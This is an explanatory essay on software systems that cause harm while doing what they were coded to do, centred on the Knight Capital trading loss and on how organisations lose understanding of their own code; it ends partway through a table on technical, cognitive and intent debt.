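# How automated systems that work as designed cause harm when their operators do not understand them

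## What it means for a system to act as designed

An automated system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task by following stored instructions, without a person deciding each step. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, brokers to send orders to stock exchanges, and governments to calculate welfare payments. When one of these systems causes harm, often no part of it has broken, though people tend to look for one that has. The program executed its instructions, and the harm came because those instructions did not match what the organisation wanted or what its staff believed would happen.

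The main cases come from finance and government: Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software lost it about $460 million in 45 minutes; Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange where programs traded at roughly 250 times the market price; Wells Fargo, a US bank whose software wrongly refused mortgage relief; and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised false debts against welfare recipients. Whether these four systems worked as designed depends on which of several things "design" refers to.

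### Intent, specification, code and belief

Suppose a shop wants software that collects its customers' payments. The shop's *intent*, meaning what the people responsible want the system to achieve, is that each customer pays once. The *specification* is the set of rules the software should follow, whether written down or assumed. Here the only rule is to send the charge to the bank and retry until a confirmation arrives. A programmer turns the rule into *code*, the instructions that a computer executes. The system's *behaviour* is what then happens in the world, here money leaving accounts. The staff's *mental model* is what they believe the system will do and why. The shop is the system's *operator*, meaning both the organisation that runs a system and the staff who oversee it, whether or not they wrote it.

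The intent behind a system, its specification, its code and its operator's understanding of it can differ in three ways. In a specification error, the rules do not express the intent, so following them exactly gives the wrong result. In an implementation error, the code does not do what the specification requires. In the third case, the code matches a sensible specification, but the operator is wrong about what it does.

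Intent is the hardest of these terms to define. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) imagined a chain of requests. The people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who writes a program to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. It is unclear whose intent the program has to satisfy, because each person passes their intent to the next as a specification, which can leave something out. Saying that a program "met its specification" therefore means little unless we know which specification and who wrote it.

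### One payment, several charges

The shop's program sends 10,000 charges over a network that loses 1% of the bank's confirmations, each independently of the others. The bank takes the money for all 10,000 charges, but about 100 confirmations never reach the program. The program sends those 100 charges again, and the bank takes the money again. About one of the new confirmations is also lost, so the program sends that charge a third time. In total, the program sends about 10,101 charges for 10,000 payments, and about 100 customers pay too much.

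In general, if the network loses a fraction *p* of confirmations, the expected number of charges per payment is

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *p*),

which is 1.0101 when *p* is 0.01. No component has failed. The program retried as its rule required, the bank executed each request it received, and a network that delivers 99% of its messages may be well within what its supplier promised. The formula also gives the result on a bad day. If half the confirmations go missing, customers pay twice on average. If the return link goes down altogether, the program keeps charging until someone stops it.

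This is a specification error. The shop wanted to charge each customer once, but it wrote a rule about confirmations instead. The usual fix is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank ignore any number it has already processed.

The same overcharging can come from an implementation error. Suppose the shop puts the unique number into the specification, but the programmer mistakenly writes code that generates a new number for each retry. The bank cannot recognise the repeats, so the total is again 10,101. A simple test that deliberately drops one confirmation and counts the charges would catch this error. Nobody would have written that test for the original program, because its specification did not include the requirement that the test checks.

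Or suppose that the specification and the code are both right, and that the bank keeps payment numbers for 24 hours, as its documentation states. An employee who thinks the bank keeps them forever resends last week's file to be safe. All 10,000 customers pay again, and the only mistake is in the employee's mental model.

Even careful people can easily make such mistakes. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) compares the designer's model of a system, the operator's model, and the system itself. The designer forms a model before the system exists. Operators learn from training based on the designer's model, and then from experience. Meanwhile, the system changes and the manuals lag behind. Operators can discover that their model is out of date only by trying things and watching the result, and highly automated systems often give them little chance to do so. An operator's wrong belief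 may therefore have been reasonable given the information they had.

An operator who understands exactly what the system does and keeps using it anyway is making a decision, which calls for a different response than ignorance does.

### Reliable parts, unsafe whole

The payment example illustrates the distinction between reliability and safety, which is central to Leveson's work on engineering accidents. Reliability is the probability that a thing satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses, including financial ones. A system can therefore cause harm even when all its parts do what their makers built them to do.

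Reliability and safety do not imply each other. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Human operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are unreliable by definition, but ignoring it sometimes prevents an accident.

Leveson's standard example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft launched in January 1999. Each of its three legs carried a sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during descent. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The cause of the spacecraft's loss remains unknown. In the scenario that Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* calls most likely, the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines about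 40 metres up, and the craft hit the surface at 22 metres per second. In that scenario, the legs worked and the software met its requirements, but their interaction destroyed the spacecraft.

Nobody can therefore certify a part as safe on its own. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* gives the example of a valve. An engineer can measure how reliably it opens and closes without knowing where it will go, but cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing the rest of the plant. Similarly, the shop's rule, "Retry until a confirmation arrives", is harmless in a program that fetches weather forecasts.

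*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure more broadly than Leveson does. Under its definition, a service also fails when it complies with a specification that did not adequately describe the system's function, so the lander's software and the shop's both failed. The disagreement is mostly about a word, since both sides put the fault in the specification. But Leveson's usage lets an investigator check for failure against a document, whereas Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures in their sense can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only after seeing its consequences. In what follows, "no component failed" has Leveson's narrower meaning.

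### Design errors without wear

Machine parts wear out and stop working, as when a fan blade cracks or a capacitor swells. Engineers handle this with redundancy. If one unit has a 20% chance of breaking down in a year, two independent units have a 4% chance of both breaking down in that year.

Software is different because, as Leveson puts it, it is the design of a machine without the machine. A general-purpose computer loads the design and becomes an autopilot or a payment processor. The design cannot wear out as the computer can, so every error in it is a design error, and a second copy contains the same error. The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight in 1996 after its guidance computer and the backup both shut down. Both had received the same unexpected input value, and shutting down was the response their designers had planned. The designers had been thinking of random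 hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense.

*Software Never Fails*, an essay on the programming blog Entropic Thoughts, goes through ten notorious software disasters and argues that the software failed in none of them, since software always does what its programmers told it to do. On this view, when software does not work, the design was wrong from the start. In philosophy, *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) defends a more guarded version. It distinguishes dysfunction, in which an artefact does not do what it should, from misfunction, in which it does its job but also has unwanted effects. It argues that software considered as a type, rather than as a particular copy running on a machine, can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction.

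The narrow claim that instructions do not decay seems right. Engineers use the term "software ageing" for when a long-running program slows down or crashes because it fails to release memory or accumulates rounding errors. This degrades the program's stored data but leaves its instructions unchanged.

The stronger claim, that the error was always there, is harder to defend. The Ariane 5 guidance software came from Ariane 4, and it included a function that the new rocket did not need after take-off. That function had done no harm on Ariane 4, but it led to the loss of the new rocket. The error lay in the mismatch between the code and its new surroundings, so it is odd to say that the Ariane 4 design had contained it all along. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) also object that treating all non-hardware faults as design errors presupposes "complete control" and would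 give software engineers wider responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts have. Their objection has some force for anyone whose program relies on libraries and outside services that other people can alter overnight. Calling something a design error identifies what needs to change but does not settle who is to blame.

### How often the code departs from its specification

Leveson claims that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the twenty years before her book came from flawed requirements, and hardly any from coding errors. The best data she cites come from Robyn Lutz, who examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that endangered the spacecraft came mostly from requirements that differed from what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the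 system. Hoare (1996), a founder of research into proving programs correct, reported a similar finding with some embarrassment for his own field. Of several thousand deaths that an analyst had attributed to dependence on computers, only about ten were due to software errors.

This evidence is old and comes from unusual places. Spacecraft software has probably lost most of its coding errors before the final tests begin, so Lutz's sample is weighted towards requirements errors. Hoare's figure counts deaths, which a wrong charge or debt notice seldom causes. At least one of the five spacecraft accidents that Leveson studied does not fit the pattern. A Titan rocket put a military satellite into a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant, which no specification called for.

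The Mars Climate Orbiter, another loss in the same group, is hard to classify. Its ground software supplied thruster data in English units where the navigators expected metric ones. According to the developers, the written interface specification required metric units, and the team had overlooked a conversion factor in an inherited formula, which would make the loss an implementation error. But Leveson also cites the journalist James Oberg, who claimed that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory never specified the units, in which case the specification was at fault. Whether the same line of code counts as an implementation error therefore depends on what the specification said.

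So specification errors matter a great deal, probably more than most programmers expect, but these studies cannot show what share of the harm in banks and benefit offices comes from such errors.

### Three senses of a convenient phrase

"The system worked as designed" can mean that it behaved as coded, as specified, or as intended. A program on sound hardware always behaves as coded, so in that sense every such program works as designed. Entropic Thoughts uses the phrase this way when it describes Knight Capital's software as working "exactly as designed", and it treats Heartbleed, a security hole that nobody wanted, the same way. The essay has a good reason for this usage, which is to get engineers to look for accidents in which nothing breaks.

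A spokesman who says that a system worked as designed may mean only that the code ran, while the audience hears that the organisation wanted this result and had thought it through. An organisation can also use "as specified" as an excuse. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the airline sued Jeppesen and Honeywell, which had supplied parts of its navigation system. The airline said that Jeppesen had kept the data for Cali's radio beacon apart from the file that held most of the others. The companies' lawyers blamed the pilots, replying that the crew could still have called up the right beacon. In effect, they argued that the product worked and its users misunderstood it. The jury still found the product defective, and assigned 17% of the responsibility to Jeppesen, 8% to Honeywell and 75% to the airline.

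In the weakest sense, every automated system trivially acts as designed, because all code executes its own instructions. The claim that a system did what its specification required and still caused harm is stronger. It can be false, as the Titan rocket shows, and when it is true it rules out some repairs. The shop's original program would have passed every test against its retry rule. A mathematical proof would not have helped either, because a proof compares a program with a model of the world and does not show that the model is right. Smith's example is the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which signalled a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because the rising moon was reflecting its radar. A program proven correct would have raised the same alarm, since none of its designers had thought of the moon.

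Each kind of gap needs a different remedy, so an organisation that misidentifies the gap will spend its money on the wrong one. Preventing specification errors requires people to ask what could go wrong in the whole system before anyone writes code, which is the purpose of methods such as Leveson's STPA hazard analysis. Implementation errors call for tests, code review and, where feasible, proof. Mistaken mental models call for accurate documentation, displays that show what the system is doing, and the removal of *dead code*, which is code that can still run although nobody intends to use it any more.

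Many real cases involve more than one gap. The Knight Capital and Wells Fargo cases fit "as designed" only in part, because both involved implementation errors that left the systems acting as coded but not as specified.

| Case | Where the gap lay | What did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Intent and specification | The requirements omitted a false signal that engineers knew about |
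| Mars Climate Orbiter | Specification and code, on the developers' account | The software supplied English units instead of metric |
| Knight Capital | Specification and code; code and belief | One server still held dead code that staff did not know could trade |
| Quoine | Code and belief | Staff did not realise that their price-quoting program had stopped |
| Wells Fargo | Specification and code | The software miscalculated attorneys' fees |
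| Robodebt | Intent and specification, though officials had warnings | The rules treated uneven earnings as steady |

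## How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it received 212 small orders from other brokers' customers. While processing them, its software traded more than 397 million shares, almost none of which the customers had ordered. Five days later a group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million, and the following year it merged with a competitor.

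The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, issued to settle its case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the web engineer John Allspaw warns his colleagues not to treat the settlement as a post-mortem, the report that engineers write to explain an accident. He argues that the SEC was looking for broken rules and hardly asked why Knight's staff acted as they did. He is right, and this omission matters below. But the SEC does give dates, counts and a consistent sequence of events for what the software did.

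### Parent orders and child orders

The software at the centre of the case was SMARS, an automated router that sent orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Brokers need routers because a large order often cannot be filled in a single trade. If a customer wants 500 shares and no exchange offers more than 100 at a good price, the router has to buy them through several smaller orders. The customer's order is called the *parent order*, and the smaller ones are *child orders*. SMARS received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent out one or more child orders for each, depending on how many shares were available.

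The child orders must never buy more shares in total than the parent order specifies. Engineers call a condition that must always hold an *invariant*. To maintain this one, a router must keep a running count of the shares it has already bought and check it before sending another child order.

### From Power Peg to the missed server

In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS feature named Power Peg. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account that its writer says is second- or third-hand, describes it as a tool for market makers, traders who offer to buy and sell at quoted prices. Each time a Power Peg order traded, the router put a new one into the market at the same price. Knight left the unused code on its live servers, where it did nothing unless an order arrived with a particular flag, a yes-or-no setting, turned on.

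In 2005, Knight moved Power Peg's share counter to an earlier point in SMARS's sequence of instructions so that another application could use it. The move disconnected Power Peg from the counter. Nobody used Power Peg any more, so it is understandable that nobody tested it afterwards. *The Knight Capital Disaster* adds that Power Peg's tests began to fail during this work and that programmers deleted them. If so, Knight discarded clear evidence of the fault, but the SEC reported only that the firm did not retest Power Peg.

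Then the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced the Retail Liquidity Program, which would start on 1 August 2012 and offer small investors better prices to attract their orders. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The code needed a flag to mark eligible orders, and Knight's programmers reused the one that had once started Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that a "yes" would start the new code instead. On any server that did not receive the update, a "yes" would still start Power Peg.

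Knight began installing the update on 27 July, a few servers at a time. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to. At the start of August, the eighth server still had Power Peg on it and lacked the new code.

Accounts differ on how the technician missed the server. According to the online account *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the technician ran a script that failed to connect to one machine but continued with the others and reported success. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the cost of software failures, also describes the script failing silently. The SEC mentioned no script, and it counted eight SMARS machines while the online account says there were ten, so the online account's details deserve some caution. Forgetting a server would be a slip by the technician, but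 a script that reported success would have given the technician good reason to think the job was finished.

### One order through the old routine

The SEC published none of Knight's code. The sketches below are a simplified guess at the logic, and they show one way in which moving a counter earlier could disable it. In the original arrangement, the routine counts the shares before every child order:

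```
while shares_bought(parent) < parent.quantity:
    send_child_order(parent.stock, 100)
```

After the move, the count happens once, before the loop begins:

```
bought = shares_bought(parent)
while bought < parent.quantity:
    send_child_order(parent.stock, 100)
```

If a parent order is for 500 shares and every child order trades in full before the next check, the original routine counts 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 shares in turn, and sends another child order after each count. The next count is 500, which is not less than the parent order's size, so the routine stops after five child orders.

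In the altered routine, the count starts at 0 and stays there. The fifth child order completes the customer's purchase. Each order after that uses Knight's money to buy 100 shares that no customer ordered, and nothing inside the loop can end it. Another part of Knight's systems correctly recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached SMARS.

The two versions look almost the same, so a programmer could easily read the altered one and approve it. Running that version with a single 500-share order would have exposed the fault.

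### What the child orders added up to

For the 212 parent orders that went through Power Peg, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which produced over 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, so the average rate was

4,000,000 / 2,700 ≈ 1,480 executions per second,

or roughly 1,500. Each execution covered about 100 shares on average. Each parent order led to almost 19,000 executions and about 1.9 million shares. If all 212 orders had run at an even pace for the whole period, each would have produced seven executions a second, and an order for 500 shares would have been full before the first second was over.

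By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74 stocks, where it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. The two sides nearly balanced, so a general rise or fall in the market would have done little damage. More likely, Knight lost the money by moving prices against itself. A firm that pushes a price up by buying has to sell afterwards, when its own buying no longer supports the price. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume while prices moved by over 5%. In 37 of those, its trades made up more than half the volume and prices moved by over 10%.

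Knight also had to exit its positions quickly. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced's *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. Knight could not cancel most of the trades. The NYSE voided only those at least 30% away from the opening price, which covered six of the 140 securities it reviewed, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*.

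Knight built up the positions in the 45 minutes usually cited, but the final loss depended on selling them. Knight first put the loss at $440 million. In October, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees, so both figures still circulate.

### What the staff saw

The first signs of trouble came before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent orders eligible for the early session, and from about 8:01 one of Knight's internal systems responded by generating e-mails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of these e-mails by 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

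The SEC called the e-mails a potential opportunity to fix the problem in time, but they were probably a poorer opportunity than their number suggests. A reader would have had to recognise the name of a feature that Knight had retired nine years earlier, and then understand why "disabled", which sounds reassuring, was bad news. Kitchen Soap asks whether the recipients had seen such messages before and had any reason to trust them, and the settlement leaves both questions open. Knight had the information in its inboxes, but nothing in the findings suggests that anyone understood it and chose to carry on.

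Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that some Knight employees and NYSE officials noticed the flood of orders almost as soon as the market opened and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange first called at about 9:35 and then called several more times. Total trading on the NYSE was 12% above its recent average in the first minute, 116% above it by the third, and six times the normal level at 9:58.

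Senior staff at Knight could see the positions growing in the "33 Account", where the firm's systems put trades they could not match to the unfilled part of any customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that pace the account would have passed its limit in the first second.

The monitoring tool, PMON, did not display the limit, so anyone using it had to know the figure already. It raised no alarms, and in heavy trading it fell behind and showed inaccurate totals. The account also held positions from several sources, so even someone who saw that the total was far too large could not quickly tell which system was causing it.

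### Why removing the good code made sense

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. Bloomberg News reported that they looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Parent orders arriving at those servers then started Power Peg, as they had on the eighth.

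The mistaken belief was that the new code had caused the trouble and that the old version was safe. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes the engineers as returning to a "known-good version". They had grounds for this. The old version had run for years without flooding the market, and the trouble began on the first morning that the new program handled live orders. What they had missed was that the old version was safe only with the old orders:

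| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Normal trading, as for years before | Power Peg sends child orders without end |
| New | Normal trading | Correct handling under the NYSE program |

Removing the update returned the seven servers to the old code (the top row), but orders kept arriving with the flag set. To restore the previous week's conditions, Knight would also have had to stop those orders, and nobody would think to do that without knowing that the flag had once meant something else.

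The public record is not detailed enough to determine how much the removal added to the loss. The SEC did not say when it happened or how many of the 212 orders came before and after it. The rise in NYSE volume by the third minute suggests that one server was doing a great deal of harm before anyone could have diagnosed the problem.

Kitchen Soap defends the engineers' decision to go back to the last version that worked, since most teams would try that after a bad release. That seems fair to the engineers, but they could also have disconnected SMARS from the market without knowing the cause. The SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to do so. Other traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they could not understand why Knight took so long, particularly on a day when new software should have put everyone on alert. That alertness may have made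 things worse by directing attention to the new code.

Accounts also differ on who stopped the trading. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight used a kill switch at 10:15, while the report on Slashdot says the exchange decided to shut the firm off after calling it repeatedly.

Knight repeatedly blamed the new software in public. The day after the accident, it attributed the orders to its "installation of trading software" and said it had removed this software from its systems, according to The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) quotes a filing of 9 August that repeated the explanation. Companies word such statements carefully for investors, so they are weak evidence of what the engineers believed by then, but a reader would have concluded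 that the new program was faulty and that removing it had solved the problem. By September the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, was saying that "in effect, we kicked the beehive," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012), and describing old software that the launch had somehow set off.

### The controls Knight had

Knight checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS, and the 212 parent orders passed because they were valid. The firm had no adequate *pre-trade control* (an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market) at the point where child orders left SMARS. In particular, it had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered. One control limited child orders to prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction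 that arrived before the opening, as these had.

Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could stop orders automatically. One of its trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but nobody had applied a similar control to the router.

The SEC brought the case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond the firm's capital limits. Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule came in and concluded that it complied. That review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they "functioned as intended", without considering what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. Later reviews had the same gap, and staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. Each control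 could be reliable, in the sense of passing its own test, while the firm as a whole was unsafe because it had no protection against its router.

It seems fair to blame Knight for this, though this is open to dispute. Even without hindsight, a $2 million limit is clearly ineffective if no system enforces it and the monitoring screen does not show it. The rule asks for "reasonably designed" controls, and Allspaw objects on Kitchen Soap that a regulator who judges reasonableness after an accident will always find it lacking, so that Knight's controls would count as adequate until the day they failed. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, noted that the regulator had issued no formal guidance on the rule and that this was its first case under it. But a reader who commented on Allspaw's post made the stronger argument that the rule had asked for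 exactly this kind of pre-trade control years in advance.

Knight had already had a similar, smaller accident in October 2011. It had tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using made-up data, and when the market opened on Monday, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to generate real price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding the test data to a checklist. These changes were sensible, but they applied only to the system that had just failed. The second could have prompted a wider review, because it implies that a system should stop when the market responds in a way nobody expected. Knight did not ask which of its other systems could send unwanted orders, or what would stop them. Kitchen Soap cautions that earlier incidents always look like omens after a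 disaster. That caution applies less to this incident, which had already cost millions and shown that wrong orders could reach the market.

In March 2012, less than five months before the accident, the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and they believed the same.

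The SEC treated the wording as a separate violation, because a firm can have processes for complying and still not comply. But correcting the wording would not have stopped any of the orders. The corrected certificate would have falsely stated that the controls complied, and nine people would have signed it in good faith.

### In what sense SMARS acted as designed

All eight servers behaved as coded, but not all of them behaved as specified. The August 2012 specification required a flagged order to start the new code. It did so on the seven servers with the update, until Knight removed the update, but on the eighth server a flagged order started Power Peg.

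Power Peg did not meet its own specification either. It was supposed to stop once the parent order was full, but since 2005 it had been unable to. Anyone who deliberately switched it on in 2012 would have got the same flood of orders. Kitchen Soap quotes Leveson telling an SEC meeting in 2012 that in many accidents each component "worked exactly the way it was expected to work". That was true of the flag, the incoming orders and the seven updated servers, but not of Power Peg.

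The specification was arguably flawed as well. As far as the findings show, nobody had required SMARS to compare its output with its input or to halt when the two diverged. Installing the software correctly on all eight servers would not have added that requirement.

On the public evidence, Knight's staff did not understand their system. They thought that the update had removed Power Peg from every server, and during the emergency they thought that the old code was safe. The SEC found that Knight "willfully" violated the rule, but in American securities law the word means only that someone knew what they were doing, whether or not they knew that it broke a rule.

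### The step that could have averted the loss

The SEC censured Knight. The firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its trading loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its software practices and controls.

The step the SEC put first was a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation, which it said could have revealed the missed server and averted the events of 1 August. It said much the same about treating the "Power Peg disabled" e-mails as alerts. It said only that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter.

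The claim about the double-check is plausible, because with the update on all eight servers, no Power Peg code would have remained for the flag to start. But the second technician would have had to examine the servers themselves. If the story of the silent script is true, the script's report showed all eight updates as successful, and a technician who only reread it would have approved the work.

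Allspaw's blog Kitchen Soap objects to this reasoning because listing what people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them, and a required review does not guarantee safety. The blog is right about what an explanation needs. Allspaw's most useful question is what made the technician confident that every server had the new code, and the SEC left it open. A script that wrongly reported success would explain that confidence, but that story is second-hand at best. The objection does not make the double-check a bad idea, since it would have taken little effort and other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code.

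Its weakness is that it guards against only one cause. The SEC added that the missing controls in SMARS had made the consequences of Knight's other shortcomings worse, which may be the more important finding. A control at the router's exit that compared shares bought with shares ordered would have worked without any information about Power Peg, the flag or the eighth server. In the example of the 500-share order, it would have blocked the sixth child order.

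## How organisations stop understanding their own code

While Knight Capital's router was flooding the market with orders, nobody at the firm seems to have been able to explain what the old Power Peg routine did and what could start it, even though Knight owned the code and employed people to maintain it.

An organisation can stop understanding its code while the software still runs normally. It loses the reasons for old choices when people leave or forget them. AI has added another cause, since a team can now install an AI-written program that none of its members had to think through.

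### What programmers know that documents leave out

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is a *theory* of the program, which exists only in the programmers' minds, and that the code and the documents explaining it are secondary.

He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics, for instance, knows that force equals mass times acceleration, understands how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and can recognise other cases like them. A programmer's theory therefore includes the reasons for the code as well as a mental model of what it will do.

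According to Naur, a programmer who has such a theory can do three things. They can say which part of the world each part of the program deals with, and where in the program a given part of the world appears, if it does. They can explain why each part of the program is the way it is. And they can find a way to make a requested change that suits the existing design.

Take the shop from earlier, whose bank ignores repeated payment numbers but keeps them for only 24 hours. Suppose the payment program contains this rule:

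```
if hours_since(charge.first_attempt) < 23:
    resend(charge)
```

A programmer sets a payment system to stop retrying unconfirmed payments after 23 hours. She knows that the bank uses payment numbers to recognise retries and deletes each number after 24 hours, so a later retry could charge the customer again. The limit leaves an hour's margin. After she changes jobs, the bank's confirmations fail over a long weekend, and the manager asks for retries to continue for three days. Her successor thinks the limit is arbitrary and changes it to 72 hours. The tests still pass because they use a simulated bank that never deletes payment numbers. The next time a payment goes through but its confirmation is missing for more than a day, the system retries it and the bank charges the customer twice.

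The first programmer had all three of Naur's abilities. She knew that the 23 stood for something in the bank's record-keeping, and why it was not 24 or 72. If the manager had made the request to her, she would have made the program check with the bank whether the payment had gone through before sending it again.

One comment beside the rule would have prevented the mistake, so some of a programmer's theory of a program can be written down. Naur claimed that some of it cannot, because a programmer deciding how to make a change has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. He thought nobody could reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody could for faces or the taste of wine.

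His main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. One group had written a compiler that worked well, and a second group wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. The second group received the full code with notes, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases the second group proposed additions that would have destroyed the design's simplicity and that ignored facilities already in the compiler and described at length in the documentation. The first group spotted this instantly each time and suggested something simpler. Later, other programmers took over the new compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

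Naur's other case is a system for monitoring factory production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it for years, since the design stage. They diagnosed faults from memory and from the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

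Both cases are anecdotes that Naur knew at first hand or heard from people who did. In the compiler case, the documents did describe the facilities that the second group missed, so the problem may have been how people read long documents rather than what writing can convey. Nobody has tested Naur's view in controlled experiments, which he complained was also true of programming methods. His conclusion that rebuilding a theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible" seems too strong. It is easier to accept that rebuilding is slow and expensive, and that the new theory may differ from the old one in ways that nobody notices until something goes wrong.

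### How a program outlives its team

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results for years. Its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. An operator who looks only at the daily output therefore cannot tell a live program from a dead one.

The code then usually decays. Programmers can make most changes in several ways that all produce the right behaviour. Some of these extend the existing design, while others add code that does not fit it, and only someone who understands the design can tell which is which. Ordinary tests do not reveal the difference, because they check only behaviour. Each addition that does not fit makes the code harder for the next person to understand, so the next change is more likely to fit badly too.

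Ordinary staff turnover is enough to leave a company with nobody who understands a particular feature of its code, even if the company promptly replaces everyone who leaves. Suppose that each member of a team has a one-in-five chance of leaving in any year. After nine years, the time between Power Peg's retirement and Knight's accident, each person has a 0.8⁹, or about 13%, chance of still being there. If three people understood the feature, the chance that all three have gone is (1 − 0.13)³, or roughly 65%.

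Naur thought that newcomers could learn a program's theory only by working closely with the people who had it, much as people learn a musical instrument. If the old team had gone, he recommended throwing the program away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh. That advice is hard for an organisation to follow when the old program contains years of corrections for unusual cases that nobody remembers.

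The programmers who stay also forget their code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had programmers look for errors planted in a short program each of them had written earlier in the same session. They reported finding about 59% of the errors by remembering their original code. They had to work out the rest, even though the code was new and only one method long. Programmers presumably remember much less of code they wrote several years ago.

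Lost knowledge also explains why dead code survives. A programmer can delete a routine safely only if someone knows that nothing else depends on it, and the people who knew may have left. Keeping the routine seems harmless because unused code does nothing, so a cautious programmer leaves it alone. The next programmer then has more code to read and another routine that might be unsafe to delete. Over time, the program accumulates unused code that nobody understands or dares to remove, and any of it could start running again if something triggers it.

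### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hurried code to borrowed money. The team saves time at first but loses more later, because messy code is slower to change. Engineers now call this *technical debt*. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two other kinds of debt, which a team can build up even when its code is tidy.

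Storey describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course that built a product quickly and then got stuck in the eighth week, when simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they had written none of it down.

*Cognitive debt* is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. *Intent debt* is the lack of any record of the system's goals, its constraints and the reasons for its design. All three debts could arise in the shop's payment program:

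| Debt | Where it lies | What suffers | In the shop's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | The ease of changing the system | The retry rule appears in four files, so each change takes four edits |
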